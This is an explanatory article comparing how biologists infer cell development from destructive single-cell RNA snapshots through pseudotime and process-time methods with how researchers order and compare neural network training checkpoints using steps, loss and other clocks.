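# Inferring developmental trajectories from snapshots: single-cell biology and neural network training checkpoints

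## What do a cell snapshot and a training checkpoint record?

Trajectory inference means reconstructing how something changed over time from records made at separate moments. Biologists developed many of its methods to study how cells develop. The usual way of measuring a cell's gene activity kills the cell, so they can measure thousands of cells from an embryo, but each cell only once. Researchers who study how artificial neural networks learn have a related problem, because a training run may last more than a hundred thousand steps but leave at most a few hundred saved copies of the network. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed a research programme on how structure forms in networks during training, and named it for its parallel with developmental biology. How far the parallel holds depends first on what the two kinds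 of record contain.

### Cells as rows in a table

To make a protein, a cell first copies the protein's gene into messenger RNA, so counting these RNA molecules gives a fair idea of which genes the cell is using. Single-cell RNA sequencing makes this count separately for each cell. In the workflow that *The single-cell revolution in transplantation* describes, researchers break tissue into loose cells and isolate each one in a droplet or tiny well. They then burst the cells open, and short strands of DNA capture the messenger RNA. Each strand carries two barcodes. One identifies the cell, so RNA from thousands of cells can be sequenced together and then sorted by computer. The other identifies the individual molecule, so that copies made before sequencing are not counted as separate molecules.

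The result is a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. The entry X<sub>ij</sub> is the number of RNA molecules of gene j detected in cell i. Sequencing captures only a small portion of a cell's RNA (Maizels, 2024, *A dynamical perspective*), so a zero may mean either that the gene was silent or that the experiment missed its RNA. Methods that detect more genes per cell also tend to handle fewer cells. According to *Advances in Single‐Cell Sequencing for Infectious Diseases*, the 10x Genomics platform handles between 1,000 and 10,000 cells per experiment and detects 500 to 1,500 genes in each, while Smart-seq2 handles about 100 cells and detects a median of about 9,100 genes.

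Nearly all existing data contain only one measurement per cell, because bursting a cell to measure it prevents any later measurement. Live-seq, a technique from 2022, avoids this by drawing a little RNA out of a living cell through a microscopic probe, so researchers can sample the same cell again. *Micro and nanoscale probes for spatiotemporal cell analysis and manipulation* describes how Live-seq's inventors profiled individual immune cells before and after exposing them to a bacterial toxin. Maizels judged such methods too laborious to use on many cells. *Non-destructive transcriptomics via vesicular export*, from April 2026, still gives that as the reason for seeking an alternative, in which engineered cells export RNA in small membrane packets.

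A *snapshot* is a set of such measurements taken at one moment, from cells that may be at different stages. Gorin, Vastola and Pachter (2023), in *Studying stochastic systems biology of the cell with single-cell genomics data*, give the example of neural progenitors, which exist only for a limited time before turning into other cells. Each progenitor in the sample may be at a different point in that process. The counts therefore reflect an average over stages of P(x, t), the distribution of RNA levels x at stage t, weighted by f(t), the probability that a sampled cell is at stage t. This mixing lets biologists look for an order of development within a single snapshot, but it also leaves them with two unknowns, P(x, t) and f(t), because the experiment does not measure f(t) separately.

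In a *time course*, experimenters take a new sample at each of several times, perhaps once a day. They know when they collected each cell, but each sample contains different cells. *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls such data unpaired, meaning that the cell in row 12 of Monday's table has no connection with the cell in row 12 of Tuesday's.

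### A moving cloud of points

Most talk of cells "choosing fates" draws on a picture that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957. A ball representing a cell rolls down a hillside whose valleys fork repeatedly, and the valley where it ends up represents the type of cell it becomes. Waddington also drew the hillside from below, where a network of guy-ropes, representing interactions between genes, pulls the surface into shape. The Briscoe Lab's *The Dynamics of Cell Fate Specification In The Single Cell Era* warns that the terrain can change while the ball is rolling. Even so, people often take the hillside for a fixed map.

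If we measure one gene in each of a hundred cells, the *state* of a cell is one number, x, and the *state space* is the line of values that x can take. With two genes the state space is a plane, and with twenty thousand it has twenty thousand dimensions. A cell's *trajectory* is its path through the state space over time. At any one time the hundred cells form a cloud of points, and the distribution of those points, without any links to earlier or later times, is a *marginal*.

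Suppose that 60 of the cells have a low level of the gene on Monday and 40 a high one, that on Tuesday 40 are low and 60 high, and that no cell has divided or died in between. A *coupling* says how much of each earlier state went to each later state:

| | Low on Tuesday | High on Tuesday | Monday's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low on Monday** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **High on Monday** | 0 | 40 | 40 |
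| **Tuesday's total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

In this coupling, twenty cells rose from low to high and the others stayed where they were. The totals would be the same if all sixty low cells had risen and all forty high cells had fallen. These totals are called marginals because they are written in the margins of the table. A destructive time course provides only the marginals, so researchers have to infer the four numbers inside the table.

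For motion in continuous time, Zhang and colleagues write the change in a cell's state over a very short interval as

dx = b(x, t) dt + σ(x, t) dw.

Here b is the *drift*, the average direction and speed of motion at state x. The second term is the *diffusion*, where w is the running total of many tiny independent random kicks and σ sets their size. If the drift is 2 molecules an hour everywhere, σ is 3 molecules per square root of an hour, and all the cells start at x = 10, then after four hours the centre of the cloud has moved to 10 + 2 × 4 = 18 and its standard deviation has grown from zero to 3 × √4 = 6. In a real tissue the drift differs from state to state, and if it points away from a boundary on both sides, a cloud straddling that boundary splits in two. An attractor, the counterpart of a valley floor, is a state where the drift is zero and the drift at neighbouring states points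 towards it.

A companion equation describes the whole cloud. If p(x, t) is the density of cells at state x, then in one dimension

∂p/∂t = −∂(bp)/∂x + ½ ∂²(σ²p)/∂x² + gp.

The first term on the right moves cells along with the drift, and the second spreads them out. The third adds and removes cells without changing any cell's state, and g is the rate of division minus the rate of death. This term is easy to forget, but it can change how we interpret the data. Suppose Monday's sixty low cells stay as they are while the forty high ones multiply to ninety. A sample of a hundred on Tuesday will again contain about forty low cells and sixty high ones, although no cell has changed its state. More generally, Maizels states that in single-cell data, many different dynamics of individual cells can produce the same population distributions.

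### What a saved network holds

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. In each training step, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples, calculates the *loss* (a measure of how wrong the predictions are), and moves every weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights after a given step.

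The weights are enough to run the network. Anyone who loads a checkpoint can give it a million inputs, inspect every intermediate number, and load it again the next day, whereas a burst cell can't be re-examined this way. But the weights alone are not enough to resume training exactly where it stopped. Most large language models learn with an *optimizer*, a rule for turning the latest errors into weight changes, that also uses information stored from earlier steps. The common optimizer Adam stores for each weight a running average of its recent gradients (the directions in which the loss would rise fastest) and another of their squares. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls this optimizer state essential for restarting a run and finds that it makes up most of a full checkpoint's size. An exact restart also requires knowing how far the run had got through its data.

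A checkpoint that contains only weights is a partial record of the run's state, much as RNA counts are a partial record of a cell, which also has proteins and a particular packing of its DNA. Scores derived from a checkpoint record even less, so two runs may reach the same loss without being in the same state. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) analyzed thirteen runs of a small language model. It matched moments from different runs by loss, accuracy, step number and two other measures, then compared what came next. It kept as counterexamples the moments that looked alike by these measures but developed differently afterward.

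How much of a training run is recorded depends on who trained the model. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of language models for studying training. The family originally had sixteen models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, each with 154 public checkpoints. The first eleven are from step 0, before any learning, and steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling up to 512. The rest are from every 1,000th step, ending at step 143,000. Each step processes 2,097,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the first eleven checkpoints cover about the first billion tokens, and from step 1,000 onward the checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart.

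Early changes can happen quickly enough for the spacing of checkpoints to matter. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that the matrix that turns a Pythia model's internal state into scores for the next word reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly from step 570 to step 1,570. This window opens just after the dense part of the checkpoint schedule ends, and it contains only one public checkpoint, at step 1,000. Other suites would have been less useful. He, Shen and colleagues chose not to use Olmo 3 because its first stage has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, TinyLlama because its first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3 because its checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart.

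The contents of each checkpoint matter as well as their density. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) released a suite of checkpoints for a newer kind of language model, which learns to recover text from noise. For most of each run, the checkpoints are 40 billion tokens apart, but all 386 are full training states, with optimizer state and data position, so anyone can resume training from any of them. Resuming is more awkward with Pythia. When a user asked on GitHub how to convert its optimizer states from the original training software's format to the more widely used Hugging Face format, the person who answered knew of no script for doing so.

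### One individual and a known rule

Pythia's checkpoint at step 4,000 is the same network as its checkpoint at step 3,000 after a thousand more updates, so nobody has to infer a coupling between them. Checkpoints from a single run give points on one trajectory but no population, whereas a time course of cells gives the marginals of a population but not the trajectories. The lack of a population matters to Hoogland and colleagues, who want to study abrupt changes in training as phase transitions. They concede that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for an individual particle, and a single training run is in that respect an individual particle. To get a distribution, someone has to train the same model many times. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has done so for small models. Its model card for *pythia-160m-seed1* lists 45 further runs with different random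 seeds, nine for each of five model sizes. Even in this population, each run is identified and can be followed through training.

The other large difference is that the drift, b, is unknown for cells and is often what biologists hope to learn. For a network, the code specifies how the weights change, and an open suite also documents the training data. Biderman and colleagues trained all their models on the same data in the same order and supply a script that regenerates every batch. Researchers can therefore return to a checkpoint and reproduce the next stretch of training, apart from small rounding differences between machines, or rerun it with a change. The team retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of a run on text in which they had made most of the pronouns feminine, and the models' gender bias fell on a targeted benchmark. A biologist can alter a gene and observe the effect, but only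 in other cells, because no one can return the same cell to an earlier time.

The training code specifies how one batch changes the weights, but not what structures will form over a thousand batches or in which part of the network.

### Runs, neurons and features

Whether identity carries over between checkpoints also depends on what a researcher follows. A whole run keeps its identity, and so does a numbered part of the network, such as a single neuron or an attention head (a component that selects which earlier words to draw information from). Head 3 of layer 2, for example, occupies the same place, with the same block of weights, at every checkpoint. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how language models handle ambiguous words, relies on this to follow the attention heads of the 14-million-weight Pythia model through all 154 checkpoints without having to match heads from one to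 the next.

A component's number identifies its position in the network but doesn't guarantee that its function stays the same. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report cases in which a network keeps using the same algorithm while the components that carry it out change. They also describe components that stay in place but change roles. For example, induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it, can later turn into heads that infer a task from a few worked examples. A study that follows "head 3" through training may therefore be describing two different mechanisms in succession.

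A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A *feature* is a direction in those activations that responds to a recognisable kind of input, such as Arabic text. Checkpoints don't include a list of features, so researchers have to extract them, commonly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few of many candidate directions. If researchers fit a new autoencoder at each checkpoint, the features are numbered afresh, so feature 40 at step 3,000 may be unrelated to feature 40 at step 4,000. Barez and colleagues state that a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another. Matching features by resemblance is also risky, as He and colleagues point out, because autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn partly different features.

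At this point a researcher studying networks, like the biologist with Monday's and Tuesday's tables, has two unpaired lists and is looking for the coupling between them. But both checkpoints still exist, so the researcher can run the same thousand sentences through each and compare which features respond to which sentence. A biologist cannot put the same cell through both Monday's and Tuesday's measurements.

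## How does pseudotime put cells in order?

Training checkpoints are labelled with their step number, but cells in a snapshot have no time label. Even in a time course, the day of collection can be a poor guide to how far a cell has developed. Trapnell, Cacchiarelli and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-temporal ordering of individual cells reveals dynamics and regulators of cell fate*, grew human myoblasts, the precursors of muscle cells, and switched them all at once to a medium in which they turn into muscle. They collected 50 to 100 cells at each of four time points, a day apart. They found markers of mature muscle at every time point after the switch, which they attributed to cells developing out of step with one another. They therefore wrote Monocle, a program that ignores the collection times and orders the cells by the similarity of their gene expression. *Pseudotime* is the number that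 such a program gives each cell to estimate how far it has advanced along a process.

### Five cells and a root

Most methods follow similar steps. An analyst first reduces thousands of gene counts to a few combined coordinates, partly to suppress noise. The program then links each cell to the cells most like it to form a neighbour graph. The analyst picks a starting cell, the *root*, and the program measures every other cell's distance from it along the links. Finally, the program looks for forks, where one path becomes two.

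Suppose we have measured only two genes in five cells, so that there is nothing to reduce:

| Cell | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Pseudotime, root A | Pseudotime, root E | Pseudotime, root C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 8 | 19 | 0 | 9 |

A is 5 units from B, B is 5 from C (√(3² + 4²), by Pythagoras), C is 5 from D, and D is 4 from E. All other pairs are at least 8 units apart. The shortest set of links that joins all five cells is therefore the chain A–B–C–D–E, and adding up the link lengths from A gives the fourth column. Sorting by straight-line distance from A would instead put E third, because the path bends and leaves E only 8.1 units from A, closer than C (8.9) or D (9.4).

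If we start from E instead, the order reverses. Gene 2, which switched on during the process when A was the root, now switches off. Gene 1 rises and then falls either way. Starting from C gives two short branches, as if C were the ancestor of two different cell types. The counts are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to choose the root.

The direction has to come from other information. Street, Risso and colleagues (2018) observed in *Slingshot* that every existing method assumed the user could identify a starting state, usually from known marker genes or collection times. Some analysts reduce the dependence on a single root cell, which might be atypical. *Pseudotime-conditioned diffusion models*, for example, describes drawing several roots at random from the earliest collection time and giving each cell the median of the resulting pseudotimes. The direction still comes from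 the collection times.

Zhang and colleagues review another approach, which relies on entropy. If p<sub>j</sub> is the share of a cell's RNA that comes from gene j, the cell's entropy is H = −Σ p<sub>j</sub> log p<sub>j</sub>. It is zero when all the RNA comes from one gene and highest when every gene contributes equally. Unspecialised cells tend to have higher entropy, so the analyst can start the ordering from the cells with the highest entropy. This replaces the choice of a root with the assumption that cells become more specialised over time. In an experiment that turns mature cells back into stem cells, that assumption would reverse the order.

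### A tree, a random walk and a curve

The original version of Monocle works much like the five-cell example. It builds a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that joins all the cells with the smallest total length, and takes the longest path through the tree as the main line of development. Cells off that path can form side branches. A cell's pseudotime is the pseudotime of the previous cell on the tree plus the distance between the two. Because the tree runs through individual cells, a few noisy cells can change its route. When Street and colleagues re-ordered 212 of the muscle cells using 50 random subsamples, Monocle's order varied more than that of any other method they compared.

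Diffusion pseudotime avoids relying on any single path. In *Diffusion pseudotime robustly reconstructs lineage branching* (2016), Haghverdi, Büttner and colleagues imagine a random walk that hops from cell to cell and is more likely to hop between cells with similar expression. The hops are a mathematical device and do not represent real changes in a cell. Let P<sub>t</sub>(x, z) be the probability that a walk starting at cell x is at cell z after t hops, and π(z) the share of time that a very long walk spends at z. Then

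M(x, z) = Σ<sub>t≥1</sub> [P<sub>t</sub>(x, z) − π(z)]

is the number of extra visits that z receives because the walk began at x. The distance between cells x and y compares their extra visits to every cell:

dpt(x, y) = √( Σ<sub>z</sub> [M(x, z) − M(y, z)]² / π(z) ).

The pseudotime of a cell x is dpt(x, r), its distance from the root cell r. For example, suppose three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row with A as the root, and a walk stays put half the time and otherwise steps to a random neighbour. In the long run, the walk spends ¼ of its time at A, ½ at B and ¼ at C. Compared with this long-run average, a walk from A makes half a visit more to A and half a visit fewer to C, a walk from C does the opposite, and a walk from B matches the average at every cell. The formula gives a distance of √2 ≈ 1.4 from A to B and √8 ≈ 2.8 from A to C, so C is twice as far along as B. Although the sum covers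 walks of every length, a computer can calculate it with a single matrix inversion.

The program finds forks by comparing cells' distances from different tips of the data. Along a single path, cells farther from one end are nearer the other. On a side branch, cells get farther from both ends, and the fork lies where this begins. Haghverdi and colleagues applied the program to 3,934 cells from early blood development, with 42 genes measured in each, and found one fork, between blood cells and cells that line blood vessels. This matched earlier work on the same data.

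Slingshot begins with clusters of similar cells and draws its spanning tree between the clusters, so no single cell can reroute the tree. The user names the starting cluster and may also name end clusters. Slingshot then fits a *principal curve*, a smooth line through the middle of the cells, along each route from start to end. It projects every cell onto the nearest point of the curve and takes the length of the curve up to that point as the cell's pseudotime. It then redraws the curve to follow the cells in their new order, and repeats these steps until the curve barely changes. Where two routes share cells, Slingshot pulls both curves towards their average, so a cell before the fork gets nearly the same pseudotime on each.

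Street and colleagues used Slingshot to recover the three known lineages in tissue from the noses of mice, after supplying one end state themselves. Diffusion pseudotime gave nine lineages on the same data, and Monocle 2, a later version of Monocle, gave two. Slingshot can miss a fork if the cells are grouped into too few clusters, and it can produce a false one if there are too many.

### When is the order a time?

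All three methods treat distance in gene expression as progress through development. *Developmental scRNAseq Trajectories in Gene- and Cell-State Space* states that this assumes development changes expression smoothly, in small steps that the sample covers densely. If a cell jumps between states, or if two different histories lead to the same expression, similar cells may not be close in development.

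The sample also has to include every stage. If cell C were missing from the example, the tree would have to connect either B to D (8.0 units) or A to E (8.1), and a tiny measurement error could produce the chain B–A–E–D. With A as the root, development would then appear to split into two branches, one leading to B and the other to E and D.

Pseudotime also requires cells to move in only one direction. A cell passing through state C on its way to D has the same coordinates as one passing through C on its way back to B, so both get the same pseudotime. Gene expression that rises and falls repeatedly causes a similar problem, and *Oscillatory differentiation dynamics fundamentally restricts the resolution of pseudotime reconstruction algorithms* argues that it limits how finely any pseudotime method can order cells. The cell cycle, in which a cell grows, copies its DNA and divides, is a closed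 loop. If we measure distance from a root on that loop, a cell a quarter-turn ahead of the root gets the same pseudotime as a cell a quarter-turn behind it.

Finally, one process has to account for most of the differences between cells. According to *Using single‐cell genomics to understand developmental processes and cell fate decisions*, an ordering may reflect development over time or gradual differences between places in a tissue. The cell cycle can also interfere, since two cells at the same stage of development may look different only because one is about to divide. Haghverdi and colleagues removed cell-cycle differences from a set of embryonic stem cells before ordering them. That was reasonable for their question, but they had to decide beforehand which process they wanted to study and which to remove.

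Even if all these conditions hold, pseudotime may not be proportional to real time, because it measures how much expression has changed, and development can speed up or slow down. In the example, the steps from A to B and from B to C are both 5 units long, but one might take eight hours and the other two. *GPseudoRank* explains that an interval of pseudotime is shorter than the corresponding interval of real time when development is slow, and longer when it is fast. One could use each cell's rank instead of its distance, but then the spacing would depend on how many cells the experimenters happened to collect at each time.

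The missing durations can sometimes be recovered from the density of cells along the path. Suppose cells enter the process at a steady rate and none divides or dies along the way. If 80 of 100 cells lie between A and B and 20 between B and C, a cell must spend four times as long in the first stretch, or eight hours of a ten-hour process. Under these conditions, the real time at pseudotime s is T × F(s), where T is the length of the process and F(s) is the fraction of cells at or before s. But if the early cells were dividing, or the later ones were more likely to burst during preparation, two stretches of five hours each could produce the same 80/20 split.

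*The transcriptome dynamics of single cells during the cell cycle* applies this reasoning to HeLa cells, a human cell line, growing out of step in a dish. It assumes that the cells are spread evenly over the cycle, so cells must move slowly through the crowded parts of the path. Even in this favourable case the assumption is approximate, because every division produces two new cells. If all cells take equally long over a cycle, a steadily growing culture contains twice as many newborn cells as cells about to divide. MAPiT, a method from *Reconstructing temporal and spatial dynamics from single-cell pseudotime*, converts pseudotime to real time for other known densities. The density on the real time scale has to come from prior knowledge, because the snapshot does not supply it.

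### Trajectories through unconnected clusters

A spanning tree joins all the cells by definition, whether or not any cell ever moved between the states it links. In the first Monocle study, a tight group of cells that lacked muscle markers branched off near the middle of the muscle trajectory. Trapnell and colleagues concluded from other marker genes that these were contaminating connective-tissue cells, which had not come from the myoblasts. Someone who knew less about muscle might have mistaken the branch for an alternative fate.

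Fang, Gorin and Pachter (2025), in *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model*, simulated cells from four separate clusters, with no movement between them, and put the data through a standard analysis. Slingshot still drew a trajectory through the clusters. A second program, tradeSeq, which looks for genes whose expression changes along pseudotime, then returned genes with plausible-looking dynamics.

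They identify two errors in this result. First, the analysis produced a false trajectory because it never tested whether clusters would explain the data better. Second, the search for changing genes was circular because it used the same counts that had produced the order. This circularity can mislead even when there are no clusters. For example, if we sort a hundred identical cells by the random noise in their counts, the genes that most influenced the sorting will seem to rise or fall along the order.

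An impressive list of genes is therefore weak evidence that a trajectory exists. Yang (2026), in *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming*, warns that snapshot trajectories are sensitive to the root and the sampling density, and that they do not show which cells descend from which. Biologists use inherited barcodes to study descent.

### Process time

Fang and colleagues trace much of the trouble to pseudotime's lack of an agreed physical meaning. Their alternative, *process time*, is how long ago a cell was at a defined starting point of the process. To estimate it they built Chronocell, a model of how cells make and lose RNA. A cell first makes unspliced RNA, then cuts out certain pieces to give spliced RNA, and eventually breaks this down. For each gene, the average amounts u and s of the two forms obey

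du/dt = α − βu,  ds/dt = βu − γs,

where α is the rate of production, β the rate of splicing and γ the rate of degradation. Chronocell assumes that α is constant within a cell state and changes abruptly when the cell enters the next state, while β and γ never change.

These equations let us estimate from RNA levels how long ago a gene switched on. When a silent gene switches on, its unspliced RNA rises as u(t) = (α/β)(1 − e<sup>−βt</sup>) and reaches half its final level at t = 0.69/β. If splicing removes half the unspliced RNA every ten minutes, a cell at half the final level switched the gene on ten minutes ago. Each gene gives only a noisy estimate, so Chronocell combines many genes to estimate a probability distribution over process times for each cell.

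However, a snapshot doesn't determine the hourly rates, because the predicted counts stay the same if every rate doubles and every cell's process time halves. Fang and colleagues therefore set the length of the process to 1 and assume, unless they have other information, that the sampled cells are spread evenly along it. This assumption specifies the unknown f(t) in Gorin and colleagues' description of a snapshot. With f(t) fixed, the model is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine a single set of rates. If a biologist knows that the whole process takes 24 hours, dividing β and γ by 24 converts them to hourly rates. The user also has to supply the branching pattern, meaning which states lead to which.

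Chronocell did well on data simulated from its own model. With 10,000 cells and 200 genes, half of which varied, the typical error was about 5% of the length of the process. Results worsened quickly under less favourable conditions. If spliced RNA has a half-life of about 30 minutes, Chronocell is unsuitable for a process with steps longer than 10 hours, because nearly all the cells have settled into a steady state and provide little information about the transitions. Even moderately uneven sampling could make the estimates completely wrong. Supplying the true sampling distribution did not fix them, because there were still too few cells in transition.

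The team compares Chronocell with a model of separate clusters to guard against false trajectories, using a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. This worked on clean simulations, but when they added realistic gene-level noise, the more complex model scored better even when it was wrong. They therefore also fit Chronocell from 100 random starting points and check whether the best-scoring fits put the cells in the same order.

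Results on four real datasets were mixed. For immune T cells, which should form clusters, a trajectory scored better than clusters, but the team rejected it because very different orders scored about equally well. They also rejected a trajectory for data from developing human forebrain, which they had expected to be continuous, because reversed orders scored as well as forward ones and most cells seemed to be near the start.

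The order was much more stable for developing red blood cells from mouse embryos. From about day 7.5, when red blood cells are thought to begin forming, process time advanced roughly in step with the embryo's age. The order was also fairly stable for dividing human eye cells, and there the team could compare the estimated degradation rates with measurements from two experiments that chemically labelled new RNA. The estimates agreed moderately with the measurements, about as well as the two experiments agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the estimated rates have physical meaning, at least for the 84 genes that passed the team's selection.

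Fang and colleagues conclude that current snapshots can support estimates of process time only when they contain many cells in transition and limited noise, and when the analyst checks each fit. A more realistic model would need even better data. The team considers frequent sampling of a well-defined process the best choice. But in neurons sampled at five times after stimulation, the results still depended on how much the team assumed process time varies among cells collected together.

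### An order without a clock

Fang and colleagues also tested several methods on data from dyngen, a simulator that does not share Chronocell's assumptions. All of the methods, including Chronocell, captured the general trend, but none recovered the true times accurately. The trend is enough for many purposes. For example, if a biologist wants to know whether gene 1 switches on before gene 2, stretching or squeezing the time axis doesn't change the answer, as long as the order and direction are right. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that descriptive methods may suit exploratory work better because they need less data and computing.

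Pseudotime order, though approximate, can also be more useful than collection times. *scTimeBench* compares methods for predicting which cell types give rise to which, training each method once with collection times and once with pseudotime. Predictions were better overall with pseudotime, although collection times did better in some tests on one dataset.

In the muscle study, Monocle's order revealed a sequence that was hidden when cells were grouped by collection day. Cells sharply switch off a gene called ID1, which allows them to switch on the muscle gene MYOG. Biologists already knew of this sequence, so it served as a check on the order. Trapnell and colleagues then sorted genes by when they rose or fell in pseudotime and looked for proteins that might control each group. They chose eleven candidates and reduced the activity of each in fresh myoblasts. For eight of the eleven, more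 of the cells turned into muscle, though the effect was statistically clear for only four. Pseudotime was not the only method that pointed to these proteins, since an analysis of bulk RNA, which averages over all the cells in a sample, had also identified some of the candidates. The experiments on living cells did not depend on the pseudotime order being correct.

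## Which clock should order training checkpoints?

A checkpoint's step number gives its exact place within its own run. Step numbers are harder to compare across runs when the models learn at different speeds. For example, a large model may perform as well at step 2,000 as a small one does at step 10,000. To compare such runs, researchers need a *clock*, a number they can calculate for every checkpoint and use to match checkpoints across runs.

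### Steps, tokens, compute and learning rate

The clock for training can be steps (updates to the weights), tokens (text processed) or compute (arithmetic operations). *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates compute as 6 × tokens × weights. The three clocks are proportional within a run if every batch is the same size, but between runs they can match very different checkpoints. Suppose model A has 1 billion weights and processes 1 million tokens per step, while model B has 10 billion weights and processes 4 million tokens per step. The checkpoint of B that matches A's step 10,000 is step 10,000 by steps, step 2,500 by tokens and step 250 by compute. Matching checkpoints by any of these clocks holds one input to training fixed but doesn't measure what the models have learned.

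Steps also differ in size. The *learning rate* scales each update, and most training schedules lower it towards the end. Qiu and colleagues call the sum of the learning rates so far *gradient flow time*. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the first half of the steps contributes three quarters of the total. If updates were small and free of noise, two runs that started with the same weights would have the same weights whenever their gradient flow times were equal, even if their schedules differed.

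Real updates are noisy because each batch is a random sample, and a higher current learning rate increases the effect of that noise on the loss. Two runs with equal totals can therefore have different losses. Qiu and colleagues corrected for this noise and closely predicted the loss curves of small models under several schedules.

### Loss curves with one shape

Another clock is the fraction of training completed. Qiu and colleagues trained models with about 10 to 80 million weights on generated images and chess games, and chose the length of each run to make the best use of its compute. Let L(t, p) be the loss of a model with p weights after t tokens, t\* the full length of its run, and L<sub>0</sub> an estimate of the lowest achievable loss. They rescaled each curve as

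ℓ(x) = [L(xt\*, p) − L<sub>0</sub>] / [L(t\*, p) − L<sub>0</sub>],

where x is the fraction completed. The curves for different sizes then fell almost exactly on top of one another.

Part of the explanation is a formula that fits many loss curves when the learning rate is constant, L = L<sub>0</sub> + t<sup>−μ</sup> + p<sup>−ν</sup>, in units that absorb the constants. For a fixed amount of compute, this loss is lowest when μt<sup>−μ</sup> = νp<sup>−ν</sup>. At the end of every such run, the data term is therefore the same multiple, r = ν/μ, of the size term. Substituting this into ℓ gives

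ℓ(x) = (r x<sup>−μ</sup> + 1) / (r + 1),

which no longer contains the model's size. If μ and ν are both 0.5, for example, a model of any size that is a quarter of the way through training has 1.5 times as much loss above the minimum as it will have at the end.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same pattern in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. The curves lined up only when the runs had the same number of tokens per weight, the same learning-rate schedule and an optimizer that averaged updates over the same share of the run. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, which differ in some of these respects, do not line up. The halfway point of one run therefore may not correspond to the halfway point of another. When runs do match in these respects, a departure from the common curve can reveal a problem. In one of Bergsma and colleagues'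 runs, it revealed a numerical fault well before the loss visibly rose.

### Loss as a clock

Researchers often use loss to match models that have learned about the same amount. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) matched models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and found that two sizes of GPT-2 learned grammatical phenomena in much the same order. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that OPT models of different sizes make similar predictions at similar perplexity.

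In a larger test, described in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens. They tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart on twelve benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve for each benchmark. The final checkpoints of 28 smaller training runs gave a similar result. All these models shared a training corpus, an architecture and a way of splitting text into tokens. Models that split text differently can have the same loss but perform differently.

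Like pseudotime, loss is a clock calculated from the state it is meant to order, and it has some of the same weaknesses. Loss can spike or drift upwards, so a run may pass through the same value several times. It is also an average, so on an equal mix of code and prose, a model with a loss of 2 on code and 4 on prose has the same overall loss as a model with the reverse.

Networks with equal loss can also differ internally. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) examined 25 runs of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, and found no correlation between a run's loss and how closely its attention heads followed grammatical structure. Barez and colleagues describe small-scale experiments in which models learn to pick up a task from examples in their input, then lose this ability while training loss is still falling.

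Matching checkpoints by loss also removes differences in learning speed from the comparison, so it suits studies of whether large and small models learn things in the same order. To find out whether new training data makes learning faster, researchers need to compare runs by tokens or compute.

### Progress from guessing to the right answers

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) maps thousands of training runs in a few dimensions and introduces a clock for image classifiers. A classifier gives a probability to each of C labels for each of N images, and all these probabilities together are its position in *prediction space*. The paper defines two points in this space: *ignorance*, where every label has probability 1/C, and *truth*, where the correct label of every image has probability 1. Training usually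 starts near ignorance and, if it succeeds, ends near truth.

To find the shortest path between these points, they take the square root of every probability. The probabilities for one image add up to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The distance between two predictions p and q for that image is the angle between their points,

d(p, q) = arccos Σ<sub>c</sub> √(p<sub>c</sub>q<sub>c</sub>),

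and the shortest path is an arc of a great circle. Let p<sub>0</sub> be ignorance, p<sub>\*</sub> truth and D the angle between them. The prediction p<sub>α</sub>, a fraction α of the way along the arc, satisfies

√p<sub>α</sub> = [sin((1 − α)D) √p<sub>0</sub> + sin(αD) √p<sub>\*</sub>] / sin D.

A network's *progress* is the value of α that brings this path closest to its own predictions p<sub>w</sub>, averaged over all the images:

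s = argmin<sub>0≤α≤1</sub> (1/N) Σ<sub>n</sub> d(p<sub>w</sub><sup>n</sup>, p<sub>α</sub><sup>n</sup>).

With one image and two labels, ignorance (a probability of 0.5 for each label) is 45° from truth. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.75 is arccos √0.75 = 30° from truth. It has covered 15 of the 45 degrees, so its progress is 1/3. At a probability of 0.933, it is 15° from truth and its progress is 2/3.

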